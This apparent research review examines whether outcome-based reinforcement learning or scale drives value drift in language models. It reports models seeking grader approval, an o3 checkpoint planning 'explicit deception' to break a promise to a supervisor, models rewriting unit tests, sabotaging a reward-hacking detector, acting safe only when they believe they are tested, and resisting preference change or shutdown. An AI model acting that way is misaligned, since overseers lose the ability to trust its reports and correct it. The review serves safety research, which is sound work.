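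The pattern isn't peculiar to these invented inputs. *Physics of RL* calls the smallest sufficient number of environments the critical diversity, and finds that it rises roughly linearly on a log-log plot as the starting probability falls. The same pattern held in simulations where environments differed from one another and habits transferred better between similar ones. Finding almost no reward-seeking in a model before reinforcement learning is therefore only limited reassurance, because training on enough environments can make up for a low starting probability.

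The argument depends heavily on its assumptions, several of which the post itself calls unrealistic. The equations assume that getting better at a task without thinking about the grader doesn't help attempts that do think about it, and that transfers between environments add up. They also include no penalty for the extra reasoning, although some developers penalise long responses. The skill gap matters most. If thinking about the grader doesn't raise the success rate, nothing in the equations makes it spread, however many environments there are. One commenter also pointed out that arithmetic transfers very well between environments and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. Varied training should therefore favour general skills of every kind, most of them unobjectionable.

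Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 3 December 2026) extends the project from reward-seeking to traits in general. Apollo is an AI safety research organisation, and the paper has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their framework, trait selection decomposition, is meant to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can remove the cause of a bad trait instead of training against its symptoms. They tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for the same total computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

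Holding computation fixed makes this prediction stronger, as the toy model's transfer formula can illustrate. If a fixed number of updates is split evenly among $N$ environments, each gets $1/N$ of them. Reward-seeking then learns at a relative rate of $(1 + (N-1)c)/N$, which for $c = 0.5$ is 0.55 with 10 environments and 0.505 with 100. A local skill that doesn't transfer learns at a rate of $1/N$, which drops from 0.1 to 0.01 over the same range. Variety therefore hardly affects how fast the general strategy grows, but it slows the local skills that would otherwise have closed the gap.

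The standard remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson is to train it on more varied examples. This doesn't correct a reward-seeker that guesses its grader correctly, because it loses no reward on any of the new examples. It does work for a model that has learned to prefer, say, the longest answer, because that model loses reward on the new examples whose correct answer is short.

### Changing what o3 believes about its grader

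To find out whether a real training run had this effect, Højmark and colleagues needed to change a model's beliefs about its grader and see whether its behaviour changed accordingly. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt isn't reliable, because a capable model may recognise the test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and submitted code in the style users preferred.

They therefore taught the beliefs by fine-tuning on synthetic documents. For each belief, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, totalling some 10 million tokens, such as memos, news articles and textbooks. Most of the beliefs concerned trivial points of Python style: whether to build a list with a compact "comprehension" or a for-loop, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether to catch errors or let the program fail. In one invented screencast, graders take comprehensions as a sign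 of expertise. In an invented company meeting, OpenAI's leadership treats double quotation marks as a matter of core values. The documents describe what someone rewards or prefers but never show an AI model acting accordingly, because the model being trained might then just copy the example.

A complication came up in early trials. Højmark and colleagues had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, and then gave it documents in which European law favoured comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse European law, and switched to comprehensions. A model that cares only about users could make the same sort of inference from a grader's preference. The final method rules this out by always setting two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and another copy learns the reverse. The measure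 of reward-seeking is the difference between the copies in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{b}{1-b}$$

Here $a$ is the share of responses containing a given feature (comprehensions, for example) for the copy that believes the grader wants that feature and the rival authority doesn't, and $b$ is the share for the copy that believes the reverse. A positive $\Delta$ means the model follows the grader's preference over the rival authority's. Log-odds keep the measure usable when a feature is already very rare or very common and its rate has little room to move.

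As a check, Højmark and colleagues applied the method to three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader. They attribute this to that version's weak training, which is plausible because the unmodified model already favoured the grader. Still, the result is a reason to trust changes between checkpoints more than the size of any single gap.

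The main experiment used four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues compared four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law) in all six possible pairs. Using three style features and two directions for each pair produced 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint. The researchers tested each model on 14 coding evaluations. Four used the task sets from the earlier check, and the other ten put a small programming job in a morally loaded setting, such as filing an airworthiness report when every sensor reading is over the legal limit. Only the style of the code counted toward the score.

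On average across the 14 evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whichever authority the grader was compared with. In the three pairs without a grader, such as users against European law, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little. This contrast is the best part of the study because it counts against two other explanations. Late checkpoints might have absorbed the documents better, or had more chance to recall them because they reasoned for longer, but either should have widened the gap in every pair. Højmark and colleagues also examined these explanations separately and found that neither could adequately account for the rise.

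The rise was uneven, though, and the researchers don't know why. It was clear on the short Python tasks and on a task about promises. It was smaller on practice exercises from a standard coding benchmark and on ethical dilemmas that included some code to write, where for some pairs it was uncertain or slightly negative.

Pretraining scale can't explain the rise, because all four checkpoints came from the same pretrained model. The study doesn't show whether a larger base model would have changed more. But Højmark and colleagues expect models that know more about their own situation to discover reward-seeking more easily from the same amount of reinforcement learning. If that knowledge increases with scale, scale and outcome rewards would be joint causes of drift, and bigger models would drift faster under the same training.

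### When honesty depends on the grader

Quotation marks have little to do with human values, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty. One set of documents described a grader that rewards completing the task at any cost and a leadership that insists on honesty. Another set described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that wants the task completed at any cost. In the test, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish its task, and the tool requires administrator rights. To get those rights, the model must promise a supervisor never to use the tool.

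| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% broke the promise | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% broke the promise | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

In one transcript, chosen for its clarity, the late checkpoint writes that the leadership treats any lie as a serious failure and that an honest report would fail the unit tests. It then describes its plan as "explicit deception" and carries it out. On a task about falsifying regulatory reports, the difference between the two beliefs was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

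When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise less often than the early checkpoint did under either belief. Reinforcement learning changed what the model's honesty depended on more than it changed the honesty itself. By most definitions this is value drift, since people generally expect a promise to bind even when nobody is grading. However, many people also behave better when someone is checking, and Højmark and colleagues have no human figure to compare with the 78 points.

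The percentages aren't estimates of how often o3 lies, because the fine-tuning itself affects honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed promise-breaking well below its rate before fine-tuning, probably because honesty comes up so often in both. At the late checkpoint, the documents about a grader that rewards completion left the rate near where it had been. So only the difference between the two beliefs is good evidence about reward-seeking. Even using that difference assumes that the documents changed nothing else important, and Højmark and colleagues did not compare the models broadly before and after fine-tuning. Each rate also comes from a single fine-tuned model. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, using an earlier version of the recipe, the final rates stayed within four percentage points of one another, which is small compared with 78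 points but less so compared with 16.

The larger weakness is that the evidence comes from one run of one model family. There are four checkpoints for coding style and only two for honesty, and none from before reinforcement learning began. On a separate set of tests for reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints behaved similarly. They reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts, and their final action served the grader in 39–42%, so part of the reward-seeking had evidently developed by the "early" checkpoint. The run also left out the safety training that OpenAI's released o3 received, which makes the effect of outcome rewards easier to isolate but means the results are weaker evidence about any released product.

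Some evidence suggests that o3 isn't a special case. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports on two of its models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders grew over training, and when researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its reward fell. The drop is evidence for the skill gap because it suggests that the model got some of its reward by thinking about the grader.

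### Models trained to cheat

If reward-seeking grows because training rewards it, then training that rewards cheating should increase it a lot. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks with unit tests that the models could edit. The reward depended only on passing the tests, and both models learned to rewrite them. Højmark and colleagues, who had no part in that training, gave the same synthetic documents to the cheating models and to the originals. They then measured how far each model's use of list comprehensions shifted in the grader's favour on short Python tasks, averaged over the three rival authorities. The shift rose from 33 percentage points to 86 for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

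The documents never mention editing tests, so the models had learned something more general than a specific trick. Redwood's researchers also independently had the impression that gpt-oss-120b adopted reward-seeking faster and more openly than Kimi. But part of the difference may come from the documents, which are all about OpenAI and may have less effect on a model from another company.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, examines how broadly learning to cheat can change a model's behavior. The researchers gave a pretrained model knowledge of ways to cheat on coding tasks, either through synthetic documents or in the prompt. One trick was to make the program exit early with a code that signals success, before any test could fail. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning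 on coding environments from Anthropic's production runs, choosing ones they knew to be exploitable.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers had expected. At about the same point in training, its behaviour got worse on evaluations unrelated to passing unit tests. When the researchers asked it about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning in which it planned to hide harmful aims behind a reassuring answer. When they had it work as a coding agent on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of attempts. Training had not rewarded the model for deceiving anyone about its goals or for damaging safety research.

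Safety training with ordinary chat prompts repaired the model's behaviour in chat but left much of the misbehaviour in agentic tasks. More varied safety training worked better, and so did preventing the cheating. Surprisingly, it also helped to tell the model during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable. With this "inoculation prompting", the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%. Højmark and colleagues point to later work in which models trained with such prompts still generalised in undesirable ways, so the remedy may be incomplete.

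MacDiarmid and colleagues supplied the cheats and picked the exploitable environments, so their percentages are weak evidence of how often ordinary training goes this wrong. The researchers do show that rewards for coding can change how a model treats people, and the argument about values depends on that link.

### Outcome rewards or flawed checks?

A defender of outcome rewards can blame all of this on bad graders. The cheating models had tests that they could edit or escape. If the tests had been sound, cheating would have brought no reward, and the models would have learned no bad lesson to generalise.

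The inoculation result supports much of this reply but also complicates it. The model was rewarded for the same cheats with and without the prompt, but it became broadly misaligned without the prompt and mostly didn't when the prompt permitted cheating. Rewarding a bad outcome therefore wasn't enough to cause broad misalignment, and it mattered whether the model was cheating against its instructions or with permission. A plausible explanation is that the model had learned from human text what sort of character breaks rules to get ahead, and that training it to break rules made that character's other traits more likely. If so, pretraining supplied the bad values and reinforcement learning selected them, which fits poorly with the view that human text teaches good values and rewards corrupt them.

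The defence is weaker for checks on agents, because many of the things people care about don't appear in the outcome. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to replace a leaged security key. It mustn't open other services' secrets or print the new key, and it must check everything that uses the old key before revoking it. A test of the final state can't detect whether the agent met these requirements. An agent can also edit the tests or report a check it never ran. The paper proposes recording the agent's actions in a form it can't alter, and giving a reward of 1 only if every requirement was met. That would close many loopholes, but someone still has to think of the requirements, and no list will cover every dishonest or callous thing an agent might do on its way to a correct result.

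Developers may not notice the flaws either. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* put models in four controlled environments with small loopholes. The models learned shortcuts such as appearing safe only when a situation looked like a test and overstating the correctness of their answers. In some cases the ordinary performance score held steady or improved while the shortcut became more common, so a developer who watched only the score would have thought that training was going well. Some shortcuts also spread through further training or became harder to remove.

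Reward-seeking can also raise a model's score when a check has no loophole. Suppose a task is to sort records by date, without specifying the order, and the hidden tests expect the newest first. A model that considers what the tests might contain is more likely to pass than one that doesn't, although it does nothing wrong and the tests are fair. In the toy model's terms, vague instructions are enough to create a skill gap. Selection here favours guessing what the examiner wants, which is far from sabotage and often amounts to guessing what the user wants. This would become a problem later, in situations where the examiner and the user want different things.

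The evidence so far doesn't show how much of the blame belongs to sound checks and how much to flawed ones. OpenAI didn't set out to reward cheating when it trained o3, so the rise in that run is the best evidence against outcome rewards in general. But production coding environments often have exploitable flaws, and some o3 checkpoints frequently searched for the script that graded them, so flawed checks may have caused some or all of the rise. The experiment on Redwood's models compares cheaters with models that had no such training. It lacks the control needed to isolate the effect of flawed checks, which is the same model trained on the same tasks for just as long, with tests it can't edit. The mathematics and code runs of Olmo 3 RL-Zero would allow a rougher comparison, because the mathematics run is graded by a program that compares a final number with the right answer, which gives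 the model little to tamper with. Finding no effect would prove little, since a 7-billion-parameter model may know too little about graders to seek their approval. But if sensitivity to the grader rose as much in the mathematics run as in the code run, flawed checks could hardly be the whole explanation.

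## The case that scale itself changes values

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, February 2025) reports several trends in values as chat models with no dedicated reasoning training get bigger. These trends should not appear if outcome rewards are the only thing that changes a model's values. The paper argues that models form firmer and more orderly preferences as they improve, without anyone training them to. It lists only chat models, with no base or reasoning models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2 and a range of sizes of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo 2.

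Scale might change a model's values because larger networks have more capacity to learn a single ranking of outcomes. A model that predicts human text has to represent what people prefer across millions of situations, and one ranking does this more compactly than a separate rule for each situation.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed the model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order. Covering all 124,750 possible pairs would have taken too many queries, so they sampled roughly 9,000, concentrating on pairs whose outcomes seemed close in value.

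They then looked for numbers that would explain the choices. Each outcome $o$ gets a utility drawn from a bell curve with mean $m_o$ and variance $v_o$. The model's chance of picking $x$ over $y$ is then

$$\Pr(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 that lies below $z$. Suppose three outcomes have mean utilities of 1, 0 and −1, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should then choose the first over the second 84% of the time, the second over the third 84% of the time, and the first over the third 98% of the time. If it keeps the first two preferences but prefers the third outcome to the first, its preferences are circular, and no set of utilities can reproduce them. The researchers therefore test the fitted utilities on pairs they held back. If the utilities predict those choices well,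 the choices follow a single ranking.

GPT-4o's utilities predicted 92.0% of its held-out preferences, according to the version of Mazeika and colleagues' paper presented at the NeurIPS conference later in 2025. A program that answered at random scored 50.3%. Across models, this accuracy had a 0.76 correlation with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Circular preferences became rarer as MMLU scores rose and occurred in under 1% of sampled triples for the largest models.

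The more capable models also came closer to maximising expected utility, which means valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If a model's utility is −1 for receiving nothing and 0.2 for receiving $100, an even chance of either should have a utility of −0.4. The researchers measured each gamble's utility separately, from comparisons involving that gamble, and calculated how far it was from the expected value. The average error had a correlation of −0.87 with MMLU scores. The error also shrank as models became more capable when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as with the result of an election.

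Three further results strengthen the case. The researchers trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, to predict the utility of an outcome from a model's internal activity. The probes did little better than chance on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but nearly as well as the fitted utilities on one with 70 billion. Utilities also became more similar across models as capability increased. Finally, larger models were more averse to having their preferences changed. The more strongly a larger model preferred A to B, the more averse it was to a future in which it would prefer B to A. Of the three results, this one looks most like a model having values of its own. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval* warns that more advanced models may show stronger goal-directed behaviour.

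Some of these trends may reflect falling noise more than new values. Suppose the true correlation between any two models' preferences is 0.9, whatever their size, but small models answer so erratically that only 40% of the variation in their measured utilities is real. Two small models will then show a correlation of 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36. If the figure for large models is 95%, two of them will show 0.86. Utilities would seem to converge with scale even though the underlying preferences were equally similar at every size. Noise would also weaken the measured link between the strength of a preference and the aversion to losing it, so falling noise could explain part of the growing resistance to change too. The probes are better evidence because they don't depend only on how consistently the model answers. But larger models represent most things more clearly, so researchers would need to show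 that probes for utilities improve more with scale than probes for, say, the sizes of animals.

Even so, a reduction in noise is a real change. If a larger model chooses the same outcome however the question is worded, its users will encounter that preference, and it hardly matters to them whether a smaller model had the same preference but showed it less consistently.

### What the forced choices measure

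Many models favour one letter when they must answer "A" or "B" but have no preference between the options. GPT-4o picked "A" when option A was $3,000 and option B was a car, and again when the researchers swapped the two. Critics took such order effects as a sign that the letters influenced the answers more than the outcomes did.

Mazeika and colleagues have a good answer to this. When they raised the sum to $10,000, GPT-4o chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both. So the model seems to answer "A" in both orders when it is indifferent. Averaging over the two orders counts those answers as a 50–50 split. If position had outweighed preference, this would have left nothing to predict, but it made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices across a wide range of models.

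The wording of the question is a harder problem. One critic reran the experiment with the released code and found that GPT-4o-mini preferred $30 for itself to a stranger being saved from terminal illness in 68% of answers when the money was option B. The model's explanation suggested that it had treated the options as two pieces of news and picked the more welcome one, without taking into account that choosing the money meant letting the stranger die. (The paper's first author tried the same prompt and found that the model always saved the life, so the 68% figure is doubtful.) When the critic then spelled out in each option what would happen to everyone involved, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed much weaker preferences between people of different nations and religions.

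Those preferences had produced the paper's most quoted result, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers got such ratios by fitting a curve to the utility of saving $N$ people from each country $X$:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

If two countries have the same slope $a$, the exchange rate between them is $e^{\Delta b / a}$, where $\Delta b$ is the difference between their values of $b$. With a slope of 0.3, a difference of 0.69 gives a ratio of 10 to 1, and halving the difference reduces it to 3.2 to 1. So a modest shift in utilities, which a change in wording might well cause, greatly changes the exchange rate.

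To check whether the utilities were stable, Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, relabelled the options and placed the question inside long software logs. The utilities from all these versions correlated strongly. But a correlation can be high even when the gaps between outcomes change in size, and the exchange rates depend on those gaps. These checks also covered only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so they don't show whether stability under rewording improves with scale. The results support only a claim about how the models rank outcomes when asked in one particular way. The evidence that GPT-4o would act on "ten lives for one" is weak.

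Reasoning before the answer also changes the results. An October 2025 comment in the *frontier llm race sex exchange rates* discussion quotes Mazeika as saying that letting models reason first brings the exchange rates "much closer to 1". The commenter concluded that the whole effect disappears, which goes further than the quotation. The lopsided ratios came from models that had to reply with a single letter, and they may be snap judgements that would change if the same models reasoned first. If so, written reasoning moves these models toward treating lives equally, which is the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning made values worse. However, this is not evidence about the effects of reasoning training.

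The discussion was about Arctotherium's rerun in *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, which applied a similar method to newer models. Like the critic's rerun, it examined how models weigh one group's lives against another's. Evidence for the trend with scale, the part that bears on the cause of value drift, still comes almost entirely from the original study.

### Whether larger models fail more consistently

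Mazeika and colleagues averaged over repeated answers before testing for consistency, so a model could give varying answers to the same question and still end up with a consistent ranking. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) studies this variation to find out whether capable models will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that does something different each time.

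They put the same question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. Their measure, "error-incoherence", is the share of the error that comes from variance. For a set of questions $q_i$, it is

$$\frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{Error}(q_i)}, \qquad \text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

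A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes cancel out on average.

Most of the questions came from MMLU, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SWE-bench (real programming tasks). The main size comparison used the Qwen3 family, up to 32 billion parameters, always in thinking mode. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, a rough guide to difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On the easy questions, their errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the researchers call this trend noisy.

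Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper repeated the test on Gemma 3 and Llama 3, chat models that reason at length only when prompted to, and found that the effect of size again depended on difficulty. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence rose with size in Gemma but not in Llama. RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, points out that Gemma's rise was slight and that its error-incoherence fell with size in the other four difficulty groups. The abstract's statement that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings" is therefore true but selective. A fair summary would be that larger models usually make more consistent errors, except perhaps on questions near the limit of what they can do.

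Reasoning length had a clearer effect than model size. For every frontier model tested and every Qwen3 size, variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that drew longer reasoning. In a regression on both factors, length predicted error-incoherence better than size did.

### An artefact of the measure

RobertM's main complaint is about the ratio. If a model's variance is 0.001 and its bias is 0.000001, nearly all of its error is incoherent, but this says nothing reassuring about its goals. A single yes/no question makes the difficulty plain. Suppose that a model misbehaves with probability $p$. Score misbehaviour as 1 and good behaviour as 0, so that the right answer is 0. The average squared error is $p$. The model's average answer is also $p$, which makes the squared bias $p^2$ and leaves a variance of $p - p^2$, or $p(1-p)$. The inconsistent share is

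$$\frac{p(1-p)}{p} = 1 - p$$

| Rate of misbehaviour | Squared bias | Variance | Inconsistent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |

A model that misbehaves in 90% of attempts is exactly as variable as one that misbehaves in 10%, but the first is scored "coherent" and the second "incoherent". Better safety training would therefore turn a "coherent" model into an "incoherent" one just by making misbehaviour rarer, even if the remaining misbehaviour were carefully planned.

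Hägele and colleagues' main measure uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of squared error, which makes the problem worse for definite answers. They replace zero probabilities with a tiny constant, $10^{-12}$. If each response counts as a definite yes or no, the inconsistent share is then almost 100% for any misbehaviour rate $p$ clearly below one half, and about $(1-p)/p$ for rates above it. The problem is milder for the frontier models, which the researchers asked to give a probability for each option.

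Combining many questions weakens the arithmetic link between error rate and error-incoherence but doesn't remove it. Two models that are each wrong 10% of the time on the same 100 questions can have very different scores. One that is always wrong on the same ten questions scores 0, while one that is wrong in a tenth of its attempts at every question scores 90% on the squared-error version. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on easy questions, which by arithmetic alone should have raised their error-incoherence, but it fell, presumably because the remaining errors were mostly firm misconceptions. The rise on hard questions is more suspect, because falling error rates could produce it without any change in how the models fail.

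The result about reasoning length isn't an artefact of this kind. Models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longer. That should have lowered their error-incoherence, but it rose. Hägele and colleagues also split the attempts at each GPQA question by whether the reasoning was longer or shorter than usual. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but the longer attempts were much less consistent.

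On four-option questions, a model's errors can become more inconsistent without becoming more frequent. If a model is wrong half the time, its inconsistent share on the squared-error measure is 50% when it always picks the same wrong option and 67% when it spreads its mistakes evenly over all three. The post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that long reasoning might spread mistakes in this way by making more of the options look plausible. That would be a property of the questions, not the model. Unusually long reasoning may also be a symptom of uncertainty. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in all but one of them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that more reasoning in itself makes a model erratic.

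*The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence" in its ICLR conference abstract and "error-incoherence" in its revised version. One of its authors, replying to RobertM, said the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. Sohl-Dickstein, another author, said that tiny bias with larger variance would be a much better position to be in. This has some merit because a capable model with a fixed wrong goal should usually pursue it every time it gets the chance, so scattered failures are some evidence that it has no such goal. However, the failures of a model with such a goal could also look scattered if randomising were its best strategy, as it is in some games, or if it misbehaved only when it thought nobody was watching and researchers couldn't tell when it thought that.

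Little of this concerns values directly, because measuring bias requires a right answer and the researchers mostly chose questions that have one. The exception is a set of questions about AI safety, including whether the model would accept being shut down. On one of these, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between accepting and refusing disconnection on almost every attempt. The researchers picked this example for its unusually high variance, but it is still some evidence against the view that capable models have settled preferences about their own future. When models answered in their own words instead of choosing from options, their replies generally varied more in meaning the longer they had reasoned.

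### The same moral reasons at every size

Models can also be too consistent. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic moral dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife. They then had other language models classify the reasons given, using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning. At stage 1 people want to avoid punishment, at stage 4 they appeal to rules and social order, and at stage 6 they appeal to universal principles.

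About 86% of the models' responses fell into stages 5 and 6, compared with about 20% for humans. Half of adults are at stage 4, according to the earlier literature from which Kasat and colleagues took both human figures. The average stage rose somewhat from small to large models, but size accounted for only 5% of the variation, and even the 8-billion-parameter Ministral averaged 5.17. The highest stage is 6, so there was little room for a larger effect.

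That 5% is less certain than its p-value of 0.003 suggests, because the test treats 234 scores as independent when they come from only 13 models, each with a single size. The paper also groups Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o by size, although its table lists no parameter count for either. Training type had no significant effect overall, but among the largest models, those with reasoning training scored higher than ordinary chat models (p = 0.039). A study of 13 models can barely detect this kind of interaction between size and training.

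Kasat and colleagues describe the models as almost robotically consistent across dilemmas. The better evidence for this is the average for each dilemma, which ranges only from 5.28 for stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. The paper cites an intraclass correlation above 0.90 for each model, but the version it uses ignores average differences between dilemmas, so it would stay the same if every model dropped two stages on the stolen food dilemma. A high value means that the models kept their positions relative to one another. According to the psychological studies the paper relies on, people vary more and may appeal to the law in one case and to human dignity in the next.

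The researchers call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that assistant training has taught models to talk like moral philosophers without reasoning like them. As evidence, they cite several models that gave high-minded reasons for choices more typical of a lower stage. They also cite Qwen3-30B Coder, a programming model with less training on moral questions, as a partial control that they say scored lower. But it averaged 5.33, above the 5.00 of the general-purpose Qwen3-32B. The judges may share the habit, since they too were trained as assistants. Still, the style is uniform across small and large models, which is to be expected if it came from fine-tuning and is difficult to explain by size.

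### Consistent values and human values

Consistency can't show whether a model's values are close to human ones. A person who counts all lives equally has perfectly consistent preferences, and so does one who always counts a compatriot's life as worth ten foreign ones. Consistency can even make a model less like people, who often contradict themselves and disagree with each other.

*Utility Engineering* reports that larger models resembled people more in some ways and less in others. People tend to discount the future hyperbolically, so that a month's delay matters a lot when it starts today and much less when it starts in three years. As MMLU scores rose, models' choices between money now and money later fitted this human pattern better. Their valuations of gambles also came closer to expected utility, a standard that people are well known to violate. The larger models were more averse to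 gaining power by force, a change most people would welcome. Mazeika and colleagues did not have human participants judge the 500 outcomes used in the study. The "citizen assembly" they used as a model of public opinion consisted of language models playing citizens.

The study supports a narrower claim about scale than its title makes. Among chat models without dedicated reasoning training, the more capable ones have more orderly preferences. This is evidence against the view that outcome rewards alone cause values to change. But the study measures capability by MMLU score, which reflects parameters, data and fine-tuning together. The seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, come closer to varying size alone, but the main correlations pool all the model families.

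The researchers also did not show that pretraining produces the preferences. They suggest that large models' utilities converge because their pretraining data overlaps, but these models also went through similar assistant training. When the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama on about 10,000 of the simulated citizens' choices, its agreement with the citizens on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. If so little training can change a model's preferences this much, ordinary assistant training could have produced many of them, and larger models might learn them more thoroughly.

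Giving the Olmo 3 checkpoints the same choices would help settle this. If the 32-billion-parameter base model already had a more orderly ranking than the 7-billion one, pretraining scale would be an independent cause. If the difference appeared only after supervised fine-tuning or preference optimization, scale would matter mainly because it makes that training more effective. The prompt would have to change, though, since base models handle questionnaires badly.

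## The case that reasoning training leaves inherited values in place

If outcome-based training acts only on habits that correlate with getting the right answer, values that don't affect correctness should survive it largely intact. On this view, a model gets its values mainly from pretraining text and fine-tuning examples, and outcome rewards mostly select among behaviors the model already has. This is compatible with o3 becoming more sensitive to its grader during training, since the habit may have already been present and raised the score.

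### The reweighting formula

Cho and colleagues derive a version of this claim from the training objective. In their model, every response follows one of a finite number of paths, which are roughly ways of approaching the problem. For a given prompt, the starting model takes path $r$ with probability $p(r)$, and that path leads to a correct answer with probability $g(r)$. Training looks for new path probabilities $q(r)$ that make the following as large as possible:

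$$F(q) = \sum_r q(r)\,g(r) \;-\; \beta \sum_r q(r)\ln\frac{q(r)}{p(r)}$$

The first sum is the new success rate. The second is the Kullback–Leibler penalty for moving away from the starting model, and $\beta$ is its weight. To find the best $q$, define

$$w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_r p(r)\,w(r), \qquad q^*(r) = \frac{p(r)\,w(r)}{Z}$$

Taking logarithms of the last expression gives $g(r) = \beta \ln\frac{q^*(r)}{p(r)} + \beta \ln Z$. Putting this into the objective leaves

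$$F(q) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*)$$

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $q = q^*$, so $q^*$ is the best policy. Ideal training multiplies each path's starting probability by $e^{g/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a path with zero probability before training still has zero probability afterward.

The effect on a trait follows in two lines. Let $s(r)$ be the probability that a response on path $r$ is honest. (Cho and colleagues use safety, but the algebra is the same for any trait.) With averages taken over the starting model, the new rate of honesty is $\mathbb{E}[sw]/\mathbb{E}[w]$. Since $\mathbb{E}[sw] = \mathbb{E}[s]\,\mathbb{E}[w] + \mathrm{Cov}(s,w)$, the change is

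$$\mathbb{E}_{q^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

Cho and colleagues present the right-hand side as an upper limit on the size of the change, but they prove an equality. Under their assumptions, the formula therefore gives the exact size of the change and its direction. If honesty is unrelated to success, the covariance is zero and honesty does not change.

Suppose the starting model takes honest paths 80% of the time. If honest and dishonest paths succeed equally often, they have the same weight and the honest share stays at 80%. Now suppose honest paths succeed half the time, dishonest ones always succeed, and $\beta$ is 0.25.

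| Path | Starting share | Success rate | Weight $e^{g/\beta}$ | Share × weight | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80% | 50% | 7.4 | 5.9 | 35% |
| Dishonest | 20% | 100% | 54.6 | 10.9 | 65% |

The covariance is −7.55 and the average weight is 16.83, which gives a change of −0.45, from 80% to 35%.

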